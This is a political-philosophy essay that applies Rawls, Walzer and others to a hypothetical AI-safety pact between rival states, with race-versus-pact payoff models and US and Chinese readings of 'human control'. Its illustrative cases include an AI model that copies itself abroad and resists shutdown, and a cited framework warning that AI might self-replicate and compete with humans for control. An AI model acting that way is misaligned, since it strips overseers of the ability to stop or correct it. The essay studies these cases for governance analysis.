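It is unclear whether the example pact has a moral object. Its compute limit and reporting deadline are matters of convenience. The survival norm behind them is a better candidate, because it forbids each state from endangering the other. Suppose engineers in A discover how to train a model as dangerous as those the limit is meant to prevent, using a tenth of the compute. A may train it if the two states have agreed only on the limit, but not if they have also agreed on the norm.

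Rawls required people to have moral grounds for their support, but he allowed those grounds to differ. In his example, one group supports toleration because of its religious faith, another because of a philosophy of individual freedom, and a third because of political values that don't depend on any wider doctrine. All three have moral grounds. (Whether parties to an AI agreement need to share their grounds is a separate question.) A minister in A who believes that God forbids gambling with innocent lives would meet Rawls's condition, but a colleague who supports the pact only because it slows B down would not. A government usually contains people of both kinds, and its commitment will depend on which of them make the decisions when compliance becomes difficult.

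Rawls's last condition was that an agreement remain stable when power shifts, which he treated as the test of whether people support it for its own sake. His example was the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century, who both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they accepted toleration, it was a modus vivendi, because either side would have abandoned it after becoming dominant.

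This test works less well for a catastrophe than for religious toleration. Suppose B's companies pull so far ahead that B can ignore A's protests. If an uncontrolled model would kill B's people too, B still has a selfish reason to want nobody to build one. B could therefore keep the pact through a complete shift in power without caring about A at all. A dominant Catholic ruler had no comparable reason to go on tolerating Protestants.

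A change in who is vulnerable would reveal more about B's motives. If B developed a defence that protected only its own population, its selfish reason to comply would largely disappear, and continued compliance would be good evidence that it valued other people's survival. A smaller change, such as B pulling ahead of A, might also weaken a selfish commitment. B could then decide that its own engineers were careful enough to work without limits, while still wanting the pact to restrain A.

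Others doubt that self-interested agreements are as fragile as Rawls supposed. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, a reply to his account of prudential reasoning, argues that a democratic modus vivendi can be robustly stable. It draws on formal models of self-enforcing democracy, in which the losers of an election accept defeat because they expect to do better by competing again than by fighting. If the argument carries over to states, A and B could have a durable pact without a shared value, so even a long-lasting pact would not prove that they had one.

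### How a truce can become a principle

Rawls believed a modus vivendi could turn into an overlapping consensus, and offered the history of toleration as an example. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. But few people derive all their political opinions from a single doctrine. They can come to value an arrangement for the good it does without asking whether it fits their religion, and when they notice a conflict, they may revise their beliefs and keep the arrangement.

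On Rawls's account of moral psychology, people also tend to trust others who are visibly trying to do their part, and this trust grows as cooperation continues to succeed. He suggested that belief in religious freedom may have spread partly because people find it hard to believe that those with whom they have long cooperated on fair terms are damned. Successful toleration also showed that people of different faiths could live together peacefully, which nobody could know until societies had done it.

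Something similar could happen to an AI pact. If A halted a run to its own disadvantage, and B did the same a year later, officials in both countries would learn that restraint was possible. Joint inspections would help by letting each side see that the other was trying. Over time, engineers might come to see an unreviewed run as wrong, not just as a violation. Nuclear restraint is the closest historical test of whether this can happen between rival states.

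But toleration had advantages that the pact would lack. Rawls acknowledged that protecting the things in Hart's minimum content can win people's allegiance. But he attributed their deeper allegiance to what liberal institutions do beyond that, which is to guarantee basic rights, put those rights beyond political bargaining, and encourage fairness and compromise. A pact that offers only protection from catastrophe gives its parties less reason to become attached to it.

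Rawls also thought that agreement on principles was useless without agreement on how to assess evidence. He proposed that citizens rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. With advanced AI, the findings that matter are often controversial. When the inspectors and A's experts disagree about a test result, both sides can appeal to science. Each may then suspect the other of choosing the interpretation that suits it, and this suspicion keeps trust from growing.

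Another problem is that the change Rawls described takes generations, while AI companies release new models every few months. A catastrophe, or a breakthrough that gave one side a decisive lead, could end the truce before anyone came to regard it as a matter of principle.

### Can a truce have moral worth?

The British political theorists John Gray and John Horton reject the idea that a modus vivendi is morally inferior. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), Gray argued that people can flourish in many ways of life, whose goods conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. He thought that people need common institutions, but not common values, to live together in peace, and that nearly every way of life has interests that make peaceful coexistence worth pursuing.

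Ferrara's *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* traces part of the disagreement to what Rawls called primary goods, the things people need whatever their plans in life. Rawls believed that these goods do not conflict, while Gray believed that they often do. Gray's view fits the choices that A and B face. Safety, prosperity and independence are all important, and two governments that value all three could reasonably balance them differently.

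In *Realism, Liberal Moralism and a Political Theory of Modus Vivendi* (2010), Horton objected to defining a modus vivendi by self-interest and the balance of power alone. People accept compromises for a mixture of reasons, some of them moral, such as a wish to spare others from violence. For Horton, a modus vivendi must secure peace and order, and the parties must find it acceptable, however reluctantly. He used the term more broadly than Rawls did, so their disagreement is partly about words. But Horton was right that an agreement can fall short of Rawls's consensus without being purely selfish.

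Ferrara thinks Gray misread Rawls, who meant the overlapping consensus as an ideal to aim for or a standard for judging societies. On this reading, a pact that fails Rawls's tests may still be well worth having.

An agreement can also have moral worth even if the parties make it for selfish reasons. If two gangs agree to a truce because fighting is bad for business, the truce may save many lives in the neighbourhood. The residents have a moral reason to support it, and so do the gangs, even if their leaders never think about the residents. A shared interest in survival is not already a shared value, but an agreement built on that interest can protect things of great moral importance. If breaking the agreement would put millions of people in danger, a state that signed it has a moral reason not to break it, whatever its reasons for signing.

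That moral reason comes from the people the pact protects, so its strength depends on whom the pact protects. A truce that moved the gangs' fighting into the next neighbourhood would give the people there no reason to support it. A pact that moved dangerous training runs to poorer countries, as Hart's minimum would allow, would likewise give the people there no reason to support it.

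## Whose survival do rival governments both want?

When a government says it wants to survive, it may mean its leaders' time in office, the regime (the ruling group and the institutions through which it governs), the state as an independent country, the population, or humanity as a whole. AI threatens each of these in a different way, and two rivals share more interest in preserving some than others.

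| What the government wants to preserve | An AI outcome that threatens it | Do A and B want the same outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Its leaders' hold on office | A fake recording discredits a president just before an election | Rarely, since B may prefer other leaders in A |
| The regime | Machine-written rumours set off unrest that the ruling party cannot contain | Rarely, since B may want A's regime to fall |
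| The state | One power gains such a military lead through AI that it can dictate to the other | No, if each is the other's main threat |
| The population | An engineered pandemic spreads, or a false AI warning starts a nuclear war | Yes, if the harm would reach both |
| Humanity | An AI system escapes control and kills or permanently disempowers everyone | Yes |

People can outlive their rulers, as most Germans did when the Nazi regime fell in 1945 and Soviet citizens did when the Soviet state dissolved in 1991. Human extinction would destroy everything else in the table, so even the most selfish government has a reason to prevent it.

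Governments with different priorities may also support the same limit on AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-run police states, but perhaps not AI systems able to permanently disempower it. They point out that a halt would reduce the lesser dangers too, so a government could support one without believing that AI might cause extinction.

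### Race or pact: an example with numbers

Suppose A must choose between the example pact and an unrestricted race with B. The race leads to catastrophe with probability c. If there is no catastrophe, A wins with probability 0.6. To A's government, victory is worth 1, defeat 0, and the pact 0.5. Catastrophe is worth −d, so d measures how much worse it is than defeat. The numbers are illustrative.

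The race is then worth 0.6 × (1 − c) − d × c. The pact is better when this is less than 0.5, which happens when c is greater than 0.1 ÷ (0.6 + d).

A leader who cares only about his regime, and who expects a victorious rival to overthrow it, will regard defeat and extinction as equally bad. For him d is 0, and he prefers the pact only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 17 per cent. A leader who cares about the population will regard extinction as much worse than defeat, because most people survive a defeat. If d is 4, she prefers the pact once the chance exceeds about 2 per cent. The two leaders could therefore choose differently even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

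The pact may endanger the regime. Foreign inspectors might learn how the ruling party monitors its citizens, or the compute limit might deny the party tools it uses for control. If these dangers reduce the pact's value to 0.3, a leader for whom d is 0 will prefer it only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 50 per cent, but a leader for whom d is 4 will prefer it once the chance exceeds about 6.5 per cent. A government that fears inspection may still accept the pact if it cares enough about what would happen to its people.

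A's confidence that it would win also matters. If A and B each think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, at least one of them is wrong, because they cannot both win. If a government put its chances at 50 per cent and the pact was worth 0.5 to it, it would gain nothing by racing, even with no risk of catastrophe.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) made a similar calculation in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They studied agreements in which devices built into AI chips would let states check how their rivals used the chips, and asked when a state would gain by cheating. They valued the agreement at 1, winning a race at no more than 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. They put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 10 per cent or more. On these assumptions, the first state to cheat would not gain by cheating if it had less than a 74 per cent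 chance of winning the race that followed.

The example with d at 0 uses the same inequality, but makes victory worth twice as much as the pact. If victory is worth only 1.5 times as much, as Aarne and Petrie assume, a state with a 60 per cent chance of winning would prefer the pact even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of state. Winning might be worth between 2 and 10 to a state that always wants more territory and resources, but would be worth little more than 1 to a state that mainly wants to keep what it has. They warn that their result is sensitive to this choice, and that cheating becomes very tempting at 2 or above unless the risk of catastrophe is also higher.

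Aarne and Petrie's figure of 10 per cent is also partly a judgement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised that figure because the respondents had allowed for the possibility that governments would cooperate.

They concede that it is unrealistic to treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They expect that correcting this could make cheating more tempting. That seems to contradict the example, where separating the two favours the pact, but the effect depends on which value changes. If A decides that defeat would be bearable and worth 0.2, while catastrophe stays at 0, the race becomes less frightening and the threshold rises from 17 to about 26 per cent. If A instead decides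 that catastrophe would be much worse, the threshold falls.

A also can't choose a pact alone, because B has to agree to it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give an example of two states that can race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at every intellectual task. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states can avoid this outcome because their own conduct affects whether their rivals race. They add in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of their figures.

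Leaders who regard defeat as no better than extinction are also dangerous because they have little to lose by attacking a rival that is close to winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state that saw its rival approaching a decisive lead would have strong incentives to sabotage or even bomb the rival's data centres.

### What Chinese and American officials put first

Preserving the regime is a very high priority in Chinese doctrine. The national security white paper of May 2025 calls political security the "lifeline" of national security and its "primary goal" (Foreign Languages Press, 2025, bilingual text). By political security it means preserving the Communist Party's position in government and the socialist system. The paper lists state power first among China's core interests, before sovereignty, territorial integrity and the people's wellbeing, and says China will never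 trade these interests away.

Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, traces the central place of regime security in Chinese policy to a framework that Xi established in 2014. In May 2023, a meeting he chaired called for both political security and better governance of AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023). In early 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, to protect "the security of the regime, the political system, as well as ideology", according to the South China Morning Post's *Safeguarding China's regime is the top priority, Xi Jinping tells Politburo* (2025).

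The same priority appears in the most detailed account of AI risk by a senior Chinese security official. In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article describing six dangers. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen began with the danger to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", which he thought hostile forces could threaten with cheap, machine-made rumours. Chen also named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not claim they had been used against China. An American official might regard the same models as a defence. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), concluded that Beijing would never give up political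 security for an international safety agreement.

Chen's order of priorities does not show that Chinese leaders don't care about the population or humanity. He runs the ministry that guards political security, so the order may partly reflect his job. Other Chinese officials have planned for a loss of control over AI, the danger that the two governments most clearly share. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a safety framework released in 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator said future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later described the loss of control as a threat to human survival.

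The white paper also denies that the party's survival could conflict with the people's. It describes the party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole" and predicts that China would fall into disarray without political security. Someone who believes this can put the party first for the people's sake. But the belief makes it harder to weigh the party's interests against the people's, because any loss for the party counts as a loss for the people.

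In his notorious remarks on nuclear war, Mao Zedong seemed to rank a political cause above human lives. Speaking to communist leaders in Moscow in November 1957, he imagined a war that killed a third or even half of the world's 2.7 billion people. He said the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would recover in time.

Historians have reason to doubt that Mao meant this ranking sincerely. He was describing a worst case, and said that he wanted peace. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so sounding unafraid was one of the few ways he could weaken an American nuclear threat. During the later split between China and the Soviet Union, the Soviets cited the passage as proof of his recklessness, while the Chinese government accused them of distorting it. When China tested its first bomb, it promised never to use nuclear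 weapons first. Even if he meant the remarks literally, Mao was putting the victory of socialism above the lives of half of humanity, not above the survival of the species. He assumed that enough people would live to enjoy the result, whereas an uncontrolled AI system might leave no survivors.

American statements often treat defeat by China as almost as bad as destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect several examples. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 says it is "imperative" for America and its allies to win the race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the same year that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He feared losing a political order, since its citizens could still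 be alive after China had won. In September 2026, Trump dismissed the fears about AI as a conspiracy and added that whoever wins in AI wins altogether, according to Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte*.

These statements show that the speakers strongly want to avoid losing, but most do not compare losing with extinction, so they are poor evidence for the value of d. Some also serve other purposes. For example, OpenAI has cited the race with China to argue against rules on the use of copyrighted material, which have little to do with survival.

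### Are elected leaders different?

The two systems differ most clearly in what happens when leaders lose power. An American president who loses an election normally leaves office safely, and the constitution remains in force. In a one-party state, the party's removal from power would end the regime, and its leaders might face prison or worse. A Chinese leader therefore has more reason to fear an inspectorate that might weaken the party's control at home.

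Elected leaders want to keep power too. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, assumes that all leaders want to stay in office and explains their different policies by the number of supporters they need. A leader who needs millions of voters must provide things that benefit nearly everyone, such as safety. One who depends on a small group of officials and generals can buy their loyalty with private rewards. On this theory, democracy gives leaders a stronger selfish reason to protect the population but doesn't make them care about it more.

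Democracies have also accepted grave risks to defend their political systems. In 1958 the philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell debated whether such risks were justified in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell thought that worldwide communist rule would be better than human extinction, because people might later regain their freedom. Hook thought that free countries should risk nuclear war rather than surrender. Four years later, President John F. Kennedy confronted the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba. He reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at one in three or more (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Kennedy tried to reduce that danger as the crisis went on, but he still insisted that the missiles be removed.

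Elected and unelected leaders thus seem to differ fundamentally in whether losing power would end the regime, but only in degree in how much danger they will accept to protect a political system. Either may also see a pact as a sacrifice. Scher and colleagues admit that their pact would give up America's technological lead and could in some ways help authoritarian rule, though they think it less dangerous in that respect than the present course. A president who thought that lead essential to American independence might value such a pact as little as a party leader who feared the inspectors.

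### Walzer's supreme emergency

Putting one's own community first can be more than selfishness. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that armies may not deliberately kill civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both close and extreme, such as massacre or enslavement. His main example was Britain in the early years of the Second World War, when it faced a possible Nazi victory and had few means of striking back except bombing German cities. He thought the exception had stopped applying well before the heaviest raids, because Britain had gained powerful allies and other ways to fight.

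Walzer also extended the exception, though more hesitantly, to a danger that threatened only one nation. In a later essay, *Emergency Ethics*, he explained that a political community passes on a way of life from one generation to the next, and that its leaders may not let it be destroyed. The loss of some territory or a change of government would not be enough to justify the exception. Protecting a leader's career or a ruling party would therefore not qualify, unless one accepted the white paper's claim that party and people are inseparable.

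The exception could justify what the example pact forbids. Suppose A's leaders believe that B is about to gain a decisive lead in AI and will use it to destroy A's way of life. They could claim a supreme emergency and start a dangerous training run that the inspectors have not approved. B's leaders could say the same about A, and each run would make the other side's fears more reasonable. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady criticised Walzer's idea for favouring states over other groups, and for being so loose that people could apply it to many lesser dangers.

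Walzer's conditions rule out many such claims. A forecast that B will dominate the world is much less certain than the presence of a hostile army across the Channel. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest, since its rivals might be only slightly behind or might steal its models. Unlike the bombing of enemy cities, a reckless training run endangers the community it is meant to save. Walzer held that no government may put its whole community's life at risk while it has any way to reduce that risk. By that standard, A could justify the run only if obeying the pact were even more dangerous to its people.

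He accepted the risk of mass death in nuclear deterrence for the time being, as a response to a standing emergency, although he thought it immoral to threaten whole populations and believed that states had to look for another way to keep the peace. A working pact would be another way to prevent domination by a rival, so while it worked, neither A nor B could claim that it had no alternative to a reckless run. If B was secretly breaking the pact, A's claim would become more plausible. The inspectors' ability to detect cheating early therefore matters morally as well as strategically, because it limits how often either state can honestly claim an emergency.

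## Does a survival norm mean the same thing in different political cultures?

Governments that want to save the same people may still disagree about what a survival norm requires. When Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain "under human control", Americans could agree. But an American might take this to mean that citizens must be able to hold the users of AI to account, while a Chinese official might take it to mean that the Communist Party must stay in charge of AI. The distinction between thin and thick morality helps explain how two governments can accept the same statement but disagree about what it requires.

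### The march in Prague

*Thick and Thin* (Walzer 1994) begins with television footage of people marching through Prague in late 1989, during the protests that ended communist rule. Some carried signs that read only "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer knew little about their culture and had never lived through what they were protesting against, but he understood the signs immediately and felt that he could have carried one.

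He thinks he understood the marchers because they meant something simple. They wanted their leaders and newspapers to stop lying to them. By justice they meant equal enforcement of the law and an end to arbitrary arrests and privileges for the party elite. They were not defending a philosopher's theory of truth or a formula for distributing income. When the same people later argued about health care, or about whether Czechs and Slovaks should share a state, they would draw on their own history and not expect foreigners to endorse the result.

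Walzer writes that "morality is thick from the beginning". People grow up with a full morality, including its stories and its religious or political language, so he doesn't see thin morality as a foundation on which each society builds. Thin morality is what strangers recognise in one another's thick moralities, and it can't stand alone. It appears separately only on special occasions, such as a crisis or a confrontation with tyranny. He compares a written code of minimal morality to Esperanto, an invented language that was meant to be neutral but is much closer to European languages than to any others.

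People in different cultures seem to agree most easily on negative demands. Walzer points out that when the prophet Isaiah condemns "grinding the face of the poor", modern readers know this is wrong, though they disagree about what justice for the poor would involve. He expects a list of minimal standards to consist mostly of prohibitions, against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. He also observes that "thinness and intensity go together": people make these few demands passionately.

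The survival norm fits this description, since it is short, urgent and negative. But a slogan carried by a protester who risks arrest is better evidence of conviction than a phrase diplomats have negotiated. Walzer also admits that Prague was culturally close to him, and asks his readers to imagine the same march in Rangoon or Beijing. Beijing had huge demonstrations in the spring of 1989, and foreigners watching on television understood many of those banners too.

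### One law for all, or many similar laws

In May 1989, months before the Prague march, *Nation and Universe* (Walzer 1989) proposed an explanation for such overlaps. Walzer contrasts two kinds of universalism. One, covering-law universalism, holds that all humanity shares one law, one justice and one correct understanding of the good society. People who think they know that law tend to be confident and may feel entitled to impose it. His examples are Christian missions, the British Empire and Marxism.

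Reiterative universalism is the view that each people works out similar principles through its own experience. Walzer finds the idea in the prophet Amos, who has God remind the Israelites that he also brought the Philistines from Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir. Liberation is good every time it happens, but each people has its own and may adopt different laws afterwards.

His reiteration thesis, that "morality is made again and again", consists of four claims:

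- Different peoples make their own moralities in response to similar experiences, especially oppression, vulnerability, fear and the exercise of power.
- The moralities they make differ, but they resemble one another as members of a family do.
- People can recognise these resemblances when they meet, and can recognise each other as makers of morality, without first finding a neutral point of view.
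- They can abstract a common code from the resemblances, but every statement of it is also an interpretation, so no statement is the single correct one.

Walzer illustrates the thesis with a hundred architects from different times and places, each designing a home, a temple or a school. None of them is looking for the one perfect building that would make all later designs unnecessary. Their buildings will still share some features, because they are all for human beings.

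Walzer says that the common code would look something like Hart's minimum content of natural law, but he reaches it by looking for what people's existing moralities share. If a society had no rule against recklessness, Hart could say that it needed one, whereas someone relying on the reiteration thesis would first have to find some basis for the rule in that society's own experience.

This makes AI a difficult case for the thesis. No people has lived through an AI catastrophe, so none can have learned the survival norm from one. Americans and Chinese do have separate experience of epidemics, industrial disasters and war, and each could extend the lessons to AI. But similar wording in their documents is weak evidence that they did so independently. In June 2019 the G20, which includes both countries, endorsed a set of AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.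 These already called for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". Later officials may have drawn the idea of human control from their own traditions or from these shared texts.

### Which humans should be in control?

Neither government defined "human control" in 2026, so the American and Chinese readings of the phrase have to be pieced together from other documents.

On a liberal-democratic reading, AI is under human control when the people who use it must answer to citizens through elections, courts and rights of appeal. In October 2022 the Biden White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of principles. It said that people should be able to reach a human who can correct an automated system's mistakes, and should be free from "unchecked surveillance". In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI,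 which requires governments to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and independent courts. The convention lets them exempt activities that protect national security.

This reading is not simply the American position. Both documents date from Biden's presidency, and the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, required only that a human take part in military decisions. He did not say to whom that person should answer.

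On a party-state reading, AI is under human control when it serves purposes the ruling party has approved. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. These rules fit the claim in the national security white paper that the party and the people are inseparable. If they are, an AI system that weakened the party would endanger everyone.

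Chinese documents also give individuals some control. In 2021 an expert committee set up by China's science ministry published ethical norms for AI under which people may decline an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. The committee presented these freedoms as part of keeping AI under human control. The American blueprint likewise called for people to be able to opt out of automated systems where appropriate. The two readings differ more sharply over control of the government's own AI, because the Chinese norms give citizens no means of overruling the party.

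### Three cases under the example pact

Suppose state A is a liberal democracy and a single party governs state B. A model trained in B copies itself onto servers abroad and keeps running after its engineers try to shut it down. This is a failure under both readings, since neither B's citizens nor its ruling party controls the model. B must report the incident within 24 hours, and the two states can respond without agreeing on who should govern B.

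They may disagree about who else should know. A's legislators and journalists would expect to hear of such an incident, while B's leaders might fear unrest and want the report kept within the inspectorate. They may also disagree about less dangerous failures. If a chatbot in B told users, despite its training, that the ruling party should fall, B's officials would see an AI system outside their control that threatened the state. A's officials would see a faulty product, and might welcome the fault. B might have to report the chatbot under the pact, because it had acted outside its operators' control.

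In the second case, B uses an AI system to follow every resident's movements and messages and to identify likely protesters. The system does exactly what officials ask, so human control is complete on the party-state reading. It has failed on the liberal-democratic reading, because residents have no say over the officials who run the system, and the surveillance makes it harder for them to gain a say. Surveillance alone doesn't explain the difference between the readings, since American agencies have also collected communications on a vast scale, and their defenders point to the judges and congressional committees that supervise them.

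A has no grounds for complaint under the pact. No AI system has escaped its operators' control, and spying on B's residents does not risk a catastrophe for all, so the survival norm does not forbid it. But Walzer's thin morality is wider than the survival norm because it also includes rules against oppression and tyranny. A's citizens could march in support of B's residents without claiming that B had broken the pact.

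In the third case, an air-defence system in B fires on one of A's aircraft without an order. Both governments would call this a failure of control, but they might disagree about how closely a human should have supervised the system. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it allows some weapons that select and attack targets on their own once someone activates them. In a paper for the 2018 arms control talks in Geneva, Chinese diplomats listed five features of the autonomous weapons that concerned them, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A weapon with an off switch seems to fall outside that description. Either government could therefore claim that a machine that chose its own targets was still under human control.

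Neither government would be satisfied with control by just any human. Suppose the air-defence system had obeyed a general who was leading a coup. A human would have controlled it, but A and B would each regard such a system in its own forces as out of control. In the United States the armed forces answer to an elected president and to Congress, and in China they answer to the party. Both readings require the person in control to have proper authority, but they differ on where that authority comes from.

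### Is the common core too vague?

One objection to thin morality is that it is too vague to settle disputes like these. The political theorist Peri Roberts argues that thin universalism needs conceptions of society and the person. For example, the meaning of "human control" depends on whether humans exercise control as individuals with rights or as a people represented by a party, and each of those ideas belongs to a thick morality.

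Walzer largely accepts this limit. Thin morality lets strangers march together for a while before they return to what he calls their own parades. When he criticises tyranny in more detail, he defends social democracy, knowing that other opponents of tyranny will not. His answer is reasonable for a protest march, but it gives little help to inspectors who must quickly decide whether an event counts as an incident.

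Walzer's later comments on war are more useful to them. In an afterword to the 2019 edition of *Thick and Thin*, he says that the rules of war are the best example of minimal morality, since even enemies at war understand them. Enemies disagree about who counts as a non-combatant and how hard soldiers must try to spare bystanders, but they can follow one another's arguments. He imagines that the protection of prisoners began with armies offering to spare their captives if the other side did the same, and that they wrote down a convention only after many failures. He allows that the bargain may have come first and entered each side's thick morality later, but thinks it more likely that both sides already believed it wrong to kill people who posed no threat and needed time to make sure the other side agreed.

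A and B could also negotiate a more precise rule that defines loss of control by facts engineers can check, such as whether the operators can stop the system and whether it has copied itself to unauthorised machines. The rule could set a minimum level of danger, which would exclude the disloyal chatbot. These definitions would settle most disputes about the escaped model and many about the air-defence system, without requiring either state to accept the other's view of who should govern. They would not help with the surveillance system, because everyone agrees that B's officials can switch it off. The dispute is about whether those officials should have such power over the residents.

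Walzer also notices that armies that break the rules of war usually deny what they did rather than challenge the rule. Their lies show that they know the rule. B would be doing the same if it hid an escaped model and, when A found out, insisted that its engineers had controlled the model throughout. But B might lie only because it feared the consequences of admitting the truth, so the lie would show that B knew what A expected of it, not that B thought the rule was right.

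Thin norms may also become thicker. Sutch (2009) argues in *International justice and the reform of global governance* that people accumulate shared judgements through successive international crises, and that these judgements can become part of how they ordinarily justify their actions. In *Thick and Thin*, Walzer thought encounters between peoples were not yet sustained enough for this. Sutch finds a more ambitious view in Walzer's later writing, which favours stronger international institutions and weaker national sovereignty. Regular talks and joint inspections could provide the sustained contact Walzer found missing. They might give "control" a fuller shared meaning, but they might also make each government more aware of what the other meant by it.

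### Does the common core smuggle in liberal values?

Other critics think the thin core contains too much, and that the extra content is liberal. As Sutch recounts, Walzer's early work on war relied on rights to life and liberty that were "somehow entailed by our sense of what it means to be a human being". Critics including Charles Beitz and David Luban challenged this work, and Walzer seemed unable to justify his moral claims without liberal universalism. Sutch thinks this was a real weakness in the early theory, and that Walzer tried to repair it with the idea of reiteration.

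In *The Moral Ontology of Walzerian Social Criticism*, Gregory finds a similar problem in Walzer's account of how people criticise their own societies. He argues that Walzer avoids relativism only by tacitly assuming a "thoroughly liberal" conception of the self, though he thinks this conception can be reconciled with the rest of the theory.

The reiteration thesis may contain a liberal assumption too. Walzer values self-determination for peoples and individuals, and he admits that he gives a low rank to nations that rank other cultures below their own. Someone who believes that history has chosen one party to lead, or that God has revealed one law, has no obvious reason to agree. Walzer makes a similar complaint about the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped to find a minimal morality in the rules of fair discussion. Walzer replied that those rules already presume much of liberal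 or social democratic equality, as Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* explains.

In the same review of the 2019 edition, the Law & Liberty reviewer also makes the opposite objection to his theory. Many cultures have permitted slavery, cruelty to defeated enemies and rigid caste divisions, so the reviewer doubts that their moralities overlap enough to supply even a decent minimum. The reviewer thinks thin morality needs a foundation in natural rights that hold whether or not a culture recognises them. That may be true, but it is a poor starting point for negotiations, because B would have to accept a philosophy that condemns its form of government before it could sign a pact about runaway AI.

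Walzer expects Americans and Europeans to state the minimum in the language of rights, because that is the language of their own thick morality. He does not claim that this language is neutral, but he assumes that others can translate it. He later offered evidence, in the afterword, that people in other cultures hold the same rules. He says that the protection of non-combatants appears in Confucian ethics, the Hindu classics, ancient Jewish texts, sharia and Catholic natural law, and that nobody can honestly call it a Western imposition.

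This evidence is most useful for the military case, because a machine that kills civilians violates a rule that many traditions developed in different ways. No rule about escaped AI models has a similar history, but the demand to control them is not especially liberal. A ruling party has at least as much reason as an electorate to want its machines to obey.

Walzer's argument that no morality can serve oppressors alone is more relevant to the surveillance system. He holds that once a morality describes a free life, anybody can claim that life. Officials in B who say that surveillance protects the residents have accepted that the residents' interests matter, and the residents can hold them to that. If the residents complain, foreigners who repeat their complaint are not bringing in a standard from outside. But if A demands that elected politicians or independent judges supervise the system,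 it is asking B to adopt part of A's thick morality.

A negative rule would be safer for the pact than the sentence Xi used. The rule "No AI system may act beyond its operators' power to stop it" does not specify who the operators should be, so neither state has to concede that the other's form of government is right. This neutrality has a drawback for A, because B's secret police could comply with the rule as fully as a hospital in A.

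## Is China's "community with a shared future for mankind" a minimal morality?

China's leaders describe what all peoples have in common as a "community with a shared future for mankind", an idea older than the talks on AI. The Chinese phrase uses the word *mingyun*, meaning fate or destiny, and official translators used to write "community of common destiny". People can share a fate without caring about one another, but members of a community usually owe each other something, so the phrase combines a fact about danger with a moral claim. *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), the white paper on the doctrine from China's State Council Information Office, opens with the factual part, that humanity has only one Earth. A rival government can easily accept that, but the moral claim is harder to accept because it comes with a programme for how states should treat one another.

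### From a party report to the constitution

In 2007 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, described the people of the mainland and Taiwan as a community of common destiny. He extended the idea to humanity in his report to the Communist Party's 18th congress in November 2012. The report added that a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others. Xi Jinping succeeded him as party leader that month, used the phrase in a speech in Moscow in March 2013, and made it central to his foreign policy.

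Xi gave a fuller account at the UN's Geneva office in January 2017. He called for lasting peace, security for all, shared prosperity, openness between cultures and a clean environment, and said states should eventually destroy all their nuclear weapons. Avoiding catastrophe was therefore one part of a much larger programme.

The Chinese Communist Party wrote the phrase into its charter in October 2017. In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, added it to the preamble of the constitution. The same amendments abolished the two-term limit on the presidency and wrote the party's leadership into the first article. Later that month the UN Human Rights Council voted 28 to 1, with 17 abstentions, to adopt a Chinese resolution containing a version of the phrase. The United States voted against it, and its delegate accused China of trying to weaken the UN's human rights system.

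Chinese leaders also apply the phrase to relations with individual countries. In July 2026 Xi told Thailand's prime minister that they should build a more stable, prosperous and sustainable China–Thailand community with a shared future (Xinhua, 2026). Here the phrase means a close partnership and has little to do with human survival.

### Common values and universal values

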